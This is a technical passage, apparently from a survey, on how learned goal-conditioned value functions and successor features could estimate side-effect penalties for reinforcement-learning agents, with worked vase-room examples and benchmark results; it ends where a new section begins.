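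The best way to choose hindsight goals may be different for a penalty than for learning to reach goals. Hindsight goals drawn from later in the same episode are always ones the agent could reach, because it did reach them. But a penalty depends most on estimates for goals that an action has put out of reach, such as any goal with an intact vase after the vase breaks. Training covers such goals only when they are among the original goals, which make up a fifth of the data when there are four hindsight goals for each original one. Drawing hindsight goals from everything the agent has ever seen works poorly for learning to reach goals, but it does include goals that are no longer possible.

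### Goals outside the training set

A penalty needs values for goals the network has never trained on, since no training set can include every goal someone might have. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) attributes a UVFA's ability to handle such goals to the network interpolating between the goal descriptions it has seen. If a goal description has entries for row, column and vase, a network trained on goals in the top left and top right corners can estimate values well for a goal in a cell between them. If every training goal had a broken vase, nothing in the training would determine the network's output for a goal with the vase intact.

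Schaul and colleagues tested interpolation in a seven-by-seven gridworld. They trained the network on a random half of the states as goals and tested it on the other half, using vectors of length seven. Its values for the held-out goals were good enough to be useful. In a three-room version, the agent performed well on the new goals after about 1,000 further samples, compared with about 100,000 when training from scratch.

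They also tried a larger jump in the four-room gridworld, training on goals in three rooms and testing on goals in the fourth. States and goals had the same format, so the two streams could share what they learned about the fourth room when it appeared as a starting point. Policy quality on the fourth-room goals was 24% ± 8%, where 0% is random movement and 100% is the best policy. That is evidence of some transfer, but a penalty based on such values would probably miss most of the damage in the fourth room.

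*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) repeats the three-room design with an agent that first chooses a skill and then acts according to it. Using separate vectors for states, goals, skills and actions worked well on unseen goals in the fourth room and outperformed ordinary UVFAs applied to the same skills. The test covered three unseen goals, with ten episodes each, in a gridworld where the agent could start in any room. It measured steps to the goal and did not measure the accuracy of the values.

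### The test inside a side-effect penalty

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used a UVFA to estimate their future-task reward, which pays the agent for keeping possible later goals achievable. They compared it with exact values in five gridworlds. Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, tests for interference, and the others test for side effects:

- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path.
- In Box, the agent has to push a box out of the way. Pushing it down traps it in a corner, and pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable.
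- In Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3, the agent collects two or three coins among as many boxes, and the quickest routes push the boxes into positions from which they can't be recovered.

The UVFA had two subnetworks, one for the starting state and one for the goal. Each had one hidden layer of 30 units and an output vector of length five. The value estimate was the sigmoid of the dot product of the two vectors. After each transition, the learner updated the estimates for ten goals, drawn at random from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. Whenever the agent visited a state not in the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one.

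The agent averaged the future-task reward over a sample of ten goals instead of all of them, both with exact values and with the UVFA. For the baseline, it sampled from its own experience of doing nothing in a given state. If it had never tried doing nothing in that state, it assumed the state would stay the same.

The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring. The exact results are averages over 10 runs, and the UVFA results are averages over 50. The "return to start" column shows an agent that gets a bonus only for being able to return to its starting state, and the last four columns show agents with the future-task reward.

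| Gridworld | No bonus | Return to start | Exact, no baseline | Exact, with baseline | UVFA, no baseline | UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

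The agent behaved perfectly with exact values and a baseline wherever that method could run. The UVFA was less reliable, but it did run on Soko-coin-3. It took 0.2 seconds per episode on the Soko-coin worlds, or about five and a half hours for 100,000 episodes.

With the UVFA, side effects were 12% of their level without an auxiliary reward in Vase, 22% in Box, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3. The share grows with the complexity of the world. The results with and without a baseline are identical in these four worlds, including their error margins, so the two columns probably come from the same runs.

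In Sushi, the UVFA agent without a baseline interfered 0.64 times per episode, compared with 1 for the agent using exact values. The lower rate came from errors in the network's estimates, so it isn't an advantage. The exact values gave a clear incentive to take the sushi off the belt, and the errors weakened it, just as they weakened the incentive to protect the vase.

An average of 0.12 could mean that every trained agent breaks the vase in about one episode in eight, or that about one agent in eight breaks it every time. The reported error margins suggest the second reading. If each of the 50 runs either always or never caused the side effect, the standard errors would be 0.046 for Vase, 0.059 for Box and 0.068 for Sushi without a baseline, which round to the reported margins of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. All-or-nothing behavior also makes sense for agents that act in deterministic environments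 and no longer explore. If the second reading is right, a designer who trains one agent gets either a safe one or one that does the damage every time.

### What the comparison leaves open

The gap between the exact and UVFA columns does not show how much harm the network itself caused, because several other things also changed.

The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and the UVFA agents used 0.95. A goal 20 steps away has a value of 0.82 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.36 with 0.95. For a goal 50 steps away, the values are 0.61 and 0.08. Even with perfect estimates, the UVFA agents would therefore have lost much less value from damage to distant goals. The lower discount factor was probably a practical choice, since a longer horizon makes it harder for a network to learn from its own estimates, and false values for unreachable goals fade more slowly.

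The exact and UVFA agents also had different rules for setting β, the strength of the auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still did its task. Exact agents had to earn the full task reward, while UVFA agents had to earn only 90% of it. The looser rule allows a stronger penalty, which should reduce side effects, so the network may be worse than the table suggests. But a larger β also magnifies the errors in the estimates.

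On Soko-coin, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the UVFA agents for 100,000. The 0.53 for Soko-coin-2 is particularly hard to interpret because more training might have reduced it.

The length of the vectors is another possible explanation. Each coin disappears for good when the agent collects it, so under the scheme described above for vases, three coins and a constant would take up four of the five entries, leaving one for three boxes and the agent's position. However, the experimenters chose a length of five after searching over 5, 10 and 50, which suggests that longer vectors did not help. Longer vectors may have been unnecessary, or harder to train with the same amount of data. The table covers only the chosen configuration, so it doesn't show which.

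The choice of training goals may have mattered most. The learner drew goals from a general store of states the agent had visited, whereas the future-task reward weights every possible state equally. This sampling also resembles the weakest of the four relabelling methods in the robot-arm tests. As exploration declined, most new entries in the store would have come from the agent's preferred route, and few from the states it was supposed to keep available.

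A more informative experiment would run the exact method with a discount of 0.95 and the 90% rule in the four worlds where it fits in memory. Any remaining difference would come from the network and its training. One could then vary the vector length and the choice of training goals separately.

### Contrastive, quasimetric and hierarchical designs

Since 2020, researchers have developed several ways to learn goal-conditioned values, mostly for robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings without further practice. These methods mainly try to fix the difficulty of learning values for distant goals. When each training target uses an estimate from only one step ahead, information about a goal 1,000 steps away has to pass through 1,000 estimates, and errors build up along the way.

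**Contrastive** methods avoid this chain by learning to distinguish states that followed a given state from states drawn from elsewhere in the data. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that this yields the values of the policy that produced the data, not the best achievable ones. Suppose the recordings of the vase room show someone who always walks clockwise. The cell just below the start is seven steps away along that route, so its estimated value is 0.48. The correct value is 0.9, because the cell can be reached in a single step down. A penalty based on such estimates would measure changes in what the person in the recordings tended to do rather than in what was possible.

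**Quasimetric** methods use networks whose distances always obey the triangle inequality, so going from s to g never takes longer than going via a third state w. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can be longer in one direction than the other. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains that the negative of the best value is exactly the length of the shortest route from s to g if the world has no randomness, each step has a reward of -1 and there is no discounting. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two network designs that always satisfy the inequality. One adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric term, which allows the way back to be longer than the way there.

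This property looks very useful for a penalty. If N is the length of the shortest route, then for any states b, x and y

N(b, y) ≥ N(b, x) − N(y, x)

Let b be the state with the vase broken and x the starting state. Suppose the network has learned that x is at least 50 steps from b. No intact state is more than four steps from x, so the network must estimate that every intact state is at least 46 steps from b. With γ = 0.9, the value at b of reaching any of them is at most about 0.008. Learning that x is hard to reach from b therefore gives all eight goals low values at b, which a dot product does not guarantee.

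The true distance from a broken vase to an intact one is infinite, but the standard definition allows only finite distances, so the network has to use a large number instead. Randomness is another complication. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that quasimetric methods improve performance on long routes but usually need stronger assumptions about the values, and can be sensitive when those assumptions fail.

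Hierarchical methods split the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal on the way to the goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. Both parts can use the same value function.

### What the benchmarks show

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared these families in *OGBench*, a benchmark with 85 datasets for learning to reach goals from recordings. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal in some of the benchmark's mazes. The plain method learns V(s, g) with no special structure. In the rows marked "short recordings", each recording covers at most four cells of the maze, so the agent has to combine up to eight recordings to reach a goal.

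| Task | Plain | Quasimetric | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, giant maze | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Moving point, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving point, maze with random teleporters | 45 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

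The quasimetric method did best with the simple moving point, where it was the only one of the four methods to combine short recordings in the giant maze. It did far worse in the maze with teleporters, which send the agent at random to one of three places, including a dead end. Park and colleagues explain that methods built for worlds without chance are too optimistic when outcomes are random, because they treat a lucky outcome as one the agent could choose. A penalty with the same bias would count a goal as still achievable if the agent could reach it by luck.

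The number of objects was as much of an obstacle as distance. When a robot arm had to arrange cubes, the best of the six methods compared succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and never with four. These results matter for side-effect penalties because a house or an office contains many objects that can move or break independently.

Zheng and colleagues made progress on distant goals in 2025 by combining a quasimetric network with multi-step targets. Their method picks a random later state from the same recording, often many steps ahead, rather than using only the next state. It computes the target from the estimate at that later state, discounted for the steps in between. The network's triangle inequality then links routes from different recordings.

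On a humanoid robot in the giant maze with short recordings, the method succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, while no method in the original benchmark exceeded 3%. Success fell to 0% with targets computed only one step ahead, and to 1.7% with targets always computed exactly 50 steps ahead. In a maze 50% larger, where routes take up to 4,000 steps, it was the only method tested that ever succeeded with the four-legged robot. It also worked on a real robot arm that had to place up to four objects one after another, although its recordings showed only single placements.

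Looking many steps ahead along recorded behaviour brings back some of the bias of the contrastive methods. The side-effect penalty needs the best achievable values, but the team's proof shows only that, in small worlds with complete data, the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded one.

These benchmarks also measure the accuracy of values only indirectly. OGBench measures how often a method reaches the goal, and this success rate can rise when a method acts better on the same values. Its hierarchical method uses the same kind of value function as the plain method but derives a policy from it differently. With the four-legged robot in the giant maze, that change alone raised success from 0% to 65%. A side-effect penalty is computed directly from the value function, so a better way of deriving a policy would not improve it.

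The evaluation goals are also places within the mazes that the recordings cover. The benchmark mostly tests new combinations of a start and a goal. The four-room tests come closer to testing kinds of goals that the network has never seen, but they are small.

None of the papers that introduce or compare these newer designs uses them in a side-effect penalty. The Soko-coin worlds would be a natural place to try this first. They have no randomness, which suits a quasimetric network, and the network's asymmetric distances can represent their irreversible pushes.

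## Describing goals as weights on shared features

A goal-conditioned network has to learn from examples how value changes with the goal, so its estimates are least reliable for kinds of goals that were missing from training. This relationship can instead be calculated for a large family of goals, those that are weighted sums of the same few features of the world, such as whether the vase is whole and where the agent stands. The agent then only has to predict how much of each feature a policy will bring about. Multiplying each prediction by the goal's weight for that feature and adding the results gives the policy's value for any goal in the family, including goals that were not considered during training.

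Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, called these predictions successor features. They wanted agents to switch quickly between tasks in one environment, as an animal looks for water when thirsty and food when hungry. A side-effect penalty would likewise use successor features to value many goals at once, both in the current state and at the baseline.

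### One prediction for each feature

The designer picks d features, each a number that the agent can read off the state. The list of these numbers in state s is φ(s). A goal is a list of d weights w, and at every step it pays

r(s) = φ(s) · w

A positive weight marks something to have more of, and a negative weight marks something to avoid. (In the UVFA formulas above, φ and ψ stood for the state and goal streams. From here on they stand for features and successor features.)

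The value of a policy π for this goal follows from the definition of value:

V^π(s₀) = E[ φ(s₀)·w + γ φ(s₁)·w + γ² φ(s₂)·w + … ]

= E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ] · w

= ψ^π(s₀) · w

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. This leaves ψ^π(s₀), a list of d numbers that does not depend on the goal. Each number is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy.

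Successor features also obey the same kind of recursion as values:

ψ^π(s) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ^π(s′) ]

where s′ is the state after the policy's next action. The learner can therefore train ψ like an ordinary value function, with each feature in the role of a reward, and each transition provides d targets.

In the vase room, let the first feature be 1 while the vase is whole and the second be 1 while the agent is in the right middle cell. With γ = 0.9, a feature that stays at 1 forever adds up to 10. Four policies matter:

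| Policy | ψ from the start, vase whole | ψ from the centre, vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Go to the right middle along the edge | (10, 6.561) | (0, 9) |
| Go to the right middle by the shortest route | (1, 8.1) | (0, 9) |
| Go to the centre and stay there | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The recursion links the two columns. On the shortest route, the agent moves from a state with features (1, 0) to one with successor features (0, 9), so the first state's successor features are (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 9) = (1, 8.1).

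Someone who cares equally about the vase and about having the agent in the right middle cell has weights w = (1, 1). With these weights, the four policies have values of 10, 16.56, 9.1 and 1 from the start. Once the vase is broken, the best policy has a value of 9, so breaking the vase lowers the best achievable value for this goal by 7.56.

Both entries of ψ must describe the same policy. If the learner chose the best next action separately for each feature, it would compute (10, 8.1) for the start. These values combine an intact vase with the short route through it, which no policy achieves.

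This structure helps with goals that an action has made unreachable, which goal-conditioned networks are rarely trained on. Once the vase breaks, the first feature stays 0. Training on any transition in a room with a broken vase therefore moves the first entry of ψ towards 0, whatever goal the agent is pursuing, and every goal that gives weight to the vase uses that entry.

The difficulty is choosing the features. With one feature for each of the room's 17 states, ψ lists the discounted time the policy will spend in each state. This is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, and it can express any reward that depends only on the state. But it brings back the original problem of size, since the room with 100 cells and five vases would need 3,200 features. Barreto and colleagues point out that a place where the reward is always zero does not need a feature.

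A shorter list of features leaves out some goals. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) wanted to discourage side effects without defining disruptions in terms of predefined state features, and hand-picking two features for the penalty conflicts with that aim. If the agent gouges the wall on its way round, neither feature changes, so the penalty is zero for every w. An agent can learn its features from experience instead, but learned features leave out goals too.

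### Reusing stored policies for a new goal

ψ^π(s) · w is the value of following one policy, π, and the best policy for a new goal may not be among the stored ones. Barreto and colleagues combine stored policies with a rule they call generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent computes ψ^π(s, a) · w for every stored policy π and every action a, where ψ^π(s, a) is the successor features for taking action a and then following π. It takes the action with the highest value and repeats the calculation in the next state, where a different stored policy may give the highest value.

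They prove that, from every state, an agent using this rule does at least as well as any of the stored policies. If the estimated values are off by at most ε, the agent falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9.

Suppose the agent has stored "stay put", learned for w = (1, 0), and "take the shortest route", learned for w = (0, 1). The new goal is (1, 1). From the start, moving right and then following the shortest route is worth 9.1, while staying put is worth 10. The value of moving up first depends on which route the stored policy then takes from the top left corner, because several are equally short and some pass through the centre. If it takes the route along the edge, moving up is worth 16.56, and the agent walks round the vase, which neither stored policy does from the start. If it takes a route through the centre, moving up is worth only 9.27,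 and the agent stays where it is.

In the second case, a penalty based on the stored policies would also be badly wrong. It would estimate this goal's value as 10 at the start and 9 after the vase breaks, a loss of 1, while the true loss is 7.56. Because a policy is missing, the estimate understates the value that was achievable before the damage, and so understates the loss.

Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss when the stored policies are the best ones for some set of solved goals w₁, w₂, and so on:

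loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max × distance from w to the nearest solved goal + ε )

Here φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature vector. The main term follows in three steps:

1. The rewards for w and for a solved goal w_j differ by at most δ = φ_max × |w − w_j| per step, so any one policy's values for the two goals differ by at most δ/(1 − γ).
2. The best policy for w is therefore worth at most δ/(1 − γ) less on w_j than on w. On w_j, the stored policy does at least as well as that.
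3. Going back to w costs the stored policy at most another δ/(1 − γ).

The argument applies to the stored policy's own value, so it also bounds the error in a penalty that uses this value. If the successor features are exact, the estimates for the current state and the baseline are each too low by between zero and the bound, so their difference is wrong by at most the bound.

However, the bound is loose. In the vase room, φ_max is √2 and the goal (1, 1) is at distance 1 from both solved goals, so the bound is 28.3, more than the goal's entire value. To guarantee a loss below 1 for every w of length up to 1, each such w would have to lie within 0.035 of a solved goal, which takes at least 800 solved goals. The four policies in the table are enough to give zero loss for all of these w.

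In practice, the rule does much better than the bound guarantees. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a world of four rooms, where the agent collected three kinds of objects and the rewards for each kind changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, their agent earned on average more than twice as much as one that reused old policies by a different method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. A simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others it had never practised.

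The reward functions used to train the stored policies can also serve as the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that this loses no expressiveness. Each successor feature is then an ordinary Q-value of one policy on one task. This suggests an extension of attainable utility preservation that needs little extra computation. An agent with 30 auxiliary reward functions already learns the best policy for each. If it also evaluated each policy on the other 29 rewards, it would have 900 values for each state and action instead of 30, and could estimate the value of any weighted sum of the 30 rewards.

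### How many policies are enough

For goals that are weighted sums of features, a finite set of policies can contain the best one for every weight vector w. The set of these policies' successor features is called a convex coverage set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds one. It assumes the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Scaling a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy, so fixing the sum loses no generality. A designer who wants negative weights can add a negated copy of each feature, which doubles the number of features, d.

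The algorithm first solves the goals that put all the weight on one feature. In the vase room these are (1, 0), where staying put is optimal and worth 10, and (0, 1), where the shortest route is optimal and worth 8.1. It then finds the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes, because the stored policies fall furthest short of the best possible value at one of them. The two policies tie at about (0.47, 0.53), where both are worth 4.74. Solving that goal yields the route along the edge, worth 8.19. The new policy ties with the shortest route at (0.15, 0.85), and solving that goal yields nothing better. No unexplored corners remain, so the algorithm stops with three policies after solving four goals.

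Alegre and colleagues prove that the process always ends and that generalized policy improvement over the finished set is optimal for every allowed w. A designer who stops early can still bound the loss. In one test, where a submarine collected treasure under a time penalty, the agent recovered every policy in the set by combining only three stored ones. On a robot arm task with four features, the method needed five iterations, and competing methods had not matched it after 15.

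*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of policies in these sets often grows exponentially with the number of features. In the vase room, if weights may be negative, a person may like or dislike each of the two features, and each of the four combinations has its own best policy. With twenty objects that the agent can affect independently, there are about a million combinations.

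Their remedy is the option keyboard, which trains a second policy to choose a new weight vector at every state. It acts by generalized policy improvement with the chosen weights, so it can switch between stored policies along the way. They prove that it can match a full coverage set with no more stored policies than the set contains, and often with fewer. It can also solve some goals that are not weighted sums of the features.

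*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proves that d policies are enough for d features if the world has no randomness, rewards have no discount, and the agent can obtain each feature without touching the others. Every feature must also be zero at the first step, which rules out features like "the vase is whole" that a penalty relies on to record what is still undamaged. Counting breakages instead meets this condition only if the agent starts at least two steps away from anything fragile. The no-discount condition matters too. The method performed poorly in a four-room test by Alegre and colleagues (2022), which used discounted rewards.

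Reusing stored policies can help an agent act well on a new goal without giving the accurate value estimate that a penalty needs. Suppose a room contains a red item and a green item, and the agent has one stored policy that collects only the red item and another that collects only the green one. For a goal that gives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each item, generalized policy improvement collects both and earns 2. But each stored policy earns only 1, so a penalty that uses the highest stored value puts the goal at 1. If the agent destroys the red item, that value is still 1 and the penalty for this goal is zero, even though the attainable reward has fallen from 2 to 1. To detect the loss, the designer has to store a policy that collects both items or learn the successor features of the combined behaviour.

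A coverage set also depends on where the agent starts. Alegre and colleagues compare policies by their value averaged over the starting states, so a policy in the set can still behave badly in states it never reaches. A careful policy never reaches a state with a broken vase, but calculating the penalty requires the policy's value in that state to measure the loss from the breakage. The starting states used for training should therefore include damaged rooms.

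### Feeding the weights to the network

Borsa and colleagues train a single network instead of storing each policy separately. The network, called a universal successor features approximator, takes a state s, an action a and a weight vector z, and outputs ψ(s, a, z), the successor features of the best policy for the goal z. The value of that policy for another goal w is ψ(s, a, z) · w.

Separating z from w lets the designer choose how to estimate a new goal. Setting z = w uses the network's direct estimate of the best policy for w, as a UVFA would. Using only the training goals as z and taking the highest result gives generalized policy improvement over stored policies. The designer can also use both. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

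With z = w, the estimate depends on interpolation, which works if the successor features change smoothly with the weights. But the best policy can change abruptly. In the vase room, it switches from the edge to the shortest route when the vase's weight falls below 0.171 times the other weight, and the first successor feature drops from 10 to 1. A smooth network will blur this jump. Estimates from stored policies avoid this problem, but the stored policies may not include a good one for w.

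Borsa and colleagues give a bound with two terms. One shrinks as the set of z vectors comes closer to w, and the other is the largest error in the successor features over the set. Adding vectors therefore shrinks the first term but can increase the second. For a penalty, errors after damage are the most dangerous. If the network wrongly predicts, for even one z, that the vase will be whole again, taking the highest value over the set selects that error and underestimates the loss.

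### Averaging over the goals

The averages that follow are a fresh derivation from the definitions above, and no published penalty appears to use them.

For a fixed policy, let Δψ be the successor features at the baseline minus those in the current state. The loss for a goal w is Δψ · w. As before, because the policy is fixed, averaging the goals first gives the exact average loss, Δψ · E[w]. If the goal distribution is symmetric about zero, so that w and −w are equally likely, E[w] is zero and so is the penalty, however much damage the agent has done. For example, the losses of people who want the vase whole cancel the gains of equally many people who want it broken.

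The absolute and truncated averages do not cancel. Suppose w has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the weights vary and which ones vary together. Then Δψ · w is a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance

σ² = Δψᵀ Σ Δψ

The average absolute value of such a number is

2 × ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = 2σ/√(2π) = √(2/π) · σ

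so the average absolute change is

√(2/π) · √(Δψᵀ Σ Δψ)

or about 0.80 σ. Losses and gains are equally likely and equally large, so the truncated average is exactly half of this.

If the two weights in the vase room are independent with variance 1, σ is the length of Δψ. For the policy of staying put, breaking the vase gives Δψ = (10, 0), so we can calculate without sampling that the average absolute change over infinitely many goals is 7.98 and the average loss is 3.99.

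People's goals are unlikely to be symmetric, since more people want a vase whole than broken. If Δψ · w has a nonzero mean μ, the average loss is μA + σB, where A is the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ and B is its density at that point. If the vase's weight has mean 1 instead of 0, the average loss for staying put rises from 3.99 to 10.83.

These formulas hold the policy fixed, but a penalty needs the best policy for each goal. For example, when the agent moves from the start to the top middle with the vase whole, the policy of going to the right middle along the edge arrives two steps earlier, so Δψ = (0, −1.539) and the average loss is 0.61. The losses occur for goals under which the agent should avoid the right middle cell, because arriving there earlier is worse. The best policy for such a goal would be a different one. With the best policy for each goal, the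 move causes no loss for any goal, and the truncated penalty is zero.

With a separate best policy for each goal, the value is the highest of several dot products, max over π of ψ^π(s) · w. This is no longer linear in w, so the loss no longer has a normal distribution and the formulas fail. The designer can sample instead:

1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the goal distribution.
2. For each one, find the highest value among the stored policies at the baseline and in the current state.
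3. Subtract, apply the truncated or absolute difference, and average.

For 1,000 goals and four policies, this takes 8,000 dot products and no further training. The amount of training does not depend on how many goals the designer draws, as it would with separate learners.

The vase room is small enough to work out what the samples converge to, again with independent weights of variance 1:

| Average change when the vase breaks | Staying put, as the only policy | Best policy for each goal |
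|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | 2.95 |
| Truncated (losses only) | 3.99 | 3.56 |
| Absolute | 7.98 | 4.17 |

The signed average is no longer zero. A person who wants the vase broken gains little from finding it already broken, because they could have broken it in one step, but a person who wants it whole loses it permanently. For the same reason, the truncated average is now about 85% of the absolute average instead of half. With a thousand samples, the standard error of the truncated average is about 0.18.

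Missing policies bias the result. If the agent has stored only the policies for staying put and taking the shortest route, the truncated average falls from 3.56 to 2.88. More samples do not correct this bias, because every sample uses the same incomplete set of policies.

### Goals that are not weighted sums

Some simple goals do not fit the formula r = φ · w. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 only when the agent is in the right middle cell and the vase is whole. No pair of weights gives 0 for each feature separately and 1 for both together. The closest fit, by least squares over the four combinations, is w = (1/3, 1/3). With these weights, breaking the vase from the starting cell lowers the estimated value by 2.52, which is less than 40% of the true loss, from 6.56 to 0.

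Adding a third feature that is 1 only when both conditions hold lets the weights represent this goal exactly. Doing this for many objects becomes computationally demanding, because twenty objects have about a million possible combinations. But damage can still raise the penalty without a feature for every combination, much as Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 for simple goal states. In the example, the fitted weights still gave a substantial loss. The approximation does distort the size of the penalty, and hence its balance with the task reward.

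In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended their bound to rewards of any form. The extra term is the largest difference between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of features, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the example's difference of 1/3 adds about 6.7 to the bound on the loss.

*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) measures the effect of misfit. Its alternative method learns the discounted probability of meeting each possible combination of features. The value is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the reward for its combination, so the method works for any reward that depends on the features.

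The two methods were compared in a four-room world where the agent collected objects of two colours and two shapes. In the general tasks, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box could have a positive reward even if other orange objects and other boxes had negative ones. Each agent went through 300 tasks of 20,000 steps each. The agent using successor features was given the closest linear fit to each reward function.

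| Average error of the linear fit | Return with successor features, relative to the general method |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | about the same |
| 1.625 | under 50% |

Rewards in the main experiment range from −1 to 1, so predicting zero everywhere would be off by at most 1. The larger error must therefore come from tasks with larger rewards. This means the test shows a trend with misfit, but the 50% figure does not apply to an ordinary set of goals.

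In a second environment, an agent drove around three markers and earned rewards for being at preferred distances from them. The agent earned less reward with successor features than with Q-learning, which started each task without transferred policies. A reward that is linear in distance can only favour being as near or as far as possible, so it cannot express a preferred distance in between. Many everyday goals also target an intermediate value, such as keeping a room at a comfortable temperature.

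For the distances, the general method divided each feature into 11 bins and treated the features separately, which is exact only if the reward is a sum of one term per feature. Covering all combinations of bins would take 1,331 entries for three features and about 26 billion for ten. When both methods had to learn their features, they performed about equally well. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda note that generalized policy improvement takes more computation with each stored task, and that nobody yet knows how best to choose a subset of the tasks.

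All of these results measure the reward an agent earned. As with goal-conditioned networks, a penalty's accuracy could decline before these returns do.

### Very few uses in safety

No published side-effect penalty appears to use successor features, although they suit the problem well. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) surveys successor features and related methods across artificial intelligence, neuroscience and cognitive science. Its main headings for artificial intelligence are exploration, transfer between tasks, hierarchical learning, planning with long jumps, and groups of agents, and none mentions side effects or safety.

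The nearest safety application is satellite inspection. In *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in simulation to fly round a satellite, inspect it and save fuel. A backup controller intervened before any unsafe manoeuvre. The weights w set the relative importance of each aim. The agent had a separate network for each successor feature, instead of one network with d outputs.

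Fuel use reportedly fell by up to a factor of 18 compared with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, when both agents trained with the backup controller. After 7.5 million steps, the version with separate networks used 12.3 units of fuel and the single-network version used 40.8. At 10 million steps the figures were 29.5 and 48.4, with very wide variation between episodes. The agent with separate networks had 9.4 million parameters, compared with 1.9 million for the single network and 0.36 million for soft actor-critic, so part of its advantage may come from its size.

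This system does not protect goals that the designer left out, because its safety comes from the backup controller's fixed limits and its features cover only aims the designer listed. The agent uses its successor features to choose actions for the current weights, whereas a side-effect penalty would use them to compare two states across a distribution of weights. That comparison needs accurate differences in ψ, which the satellite experiments did not measure.

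## Learning the features from data, and the goals they leave out

Successor features give values only for goals that a designer's features can express. A learner can avoid this restriction by predicting future states, because the value of any reward follows from how long the agent will spend in each state. A large world has too many states for that, so the forward-backward representation compresses the predictions into two learned vectors of fixed length. The features then come from training, but the length of the vectors still limits which goals can affect a penalty.

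### Predicting the time spent in every state

The successor measure of a policy π is the discounted time the agent will spend in each state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

M^π(s, a, s′) = Σ over t ≥ 0 of γ^t · Pr(s_t = s′)

These numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Some researchers multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. With finitely many states, the successor measure is the successor representation from the previous section. In a continuous world the chance of landing on one exact state is zero, so the measure gives the time spent in regions instead.

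Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there gives the policy's value for any reward r that depends on the state:

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of M^π(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

The table shows the successor measure in the vase room for two ways of going from the start to the right middle cell and staying there.

| State | Shortest route | Route along the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Centre, vase broken | 0.9 | 0 |
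| Top left, vase intact | 0 | 0.9 |
| Top middle, vase intact | 0 | 0.81 |
| Top right, vase intact | 0 | 0.729 |
| Right middle, vase broken | 8.1 | 0 |
| Right middle, vase intact | 0 | 6.561 |

The two hand-picked features could not express a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step only when the agent is in the right middle cell and the vase is whole. Here the last row gives that goal's value, which is 0 for the shortest route and 6.561 for the edge route.

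However, the table is valid for only one policy. The room has 85 state-action pairs, so the table for one policy has as many entries as the Q-values for all 17 goals combined, and each goal may need a different policy.

### Two vectors in place of the table

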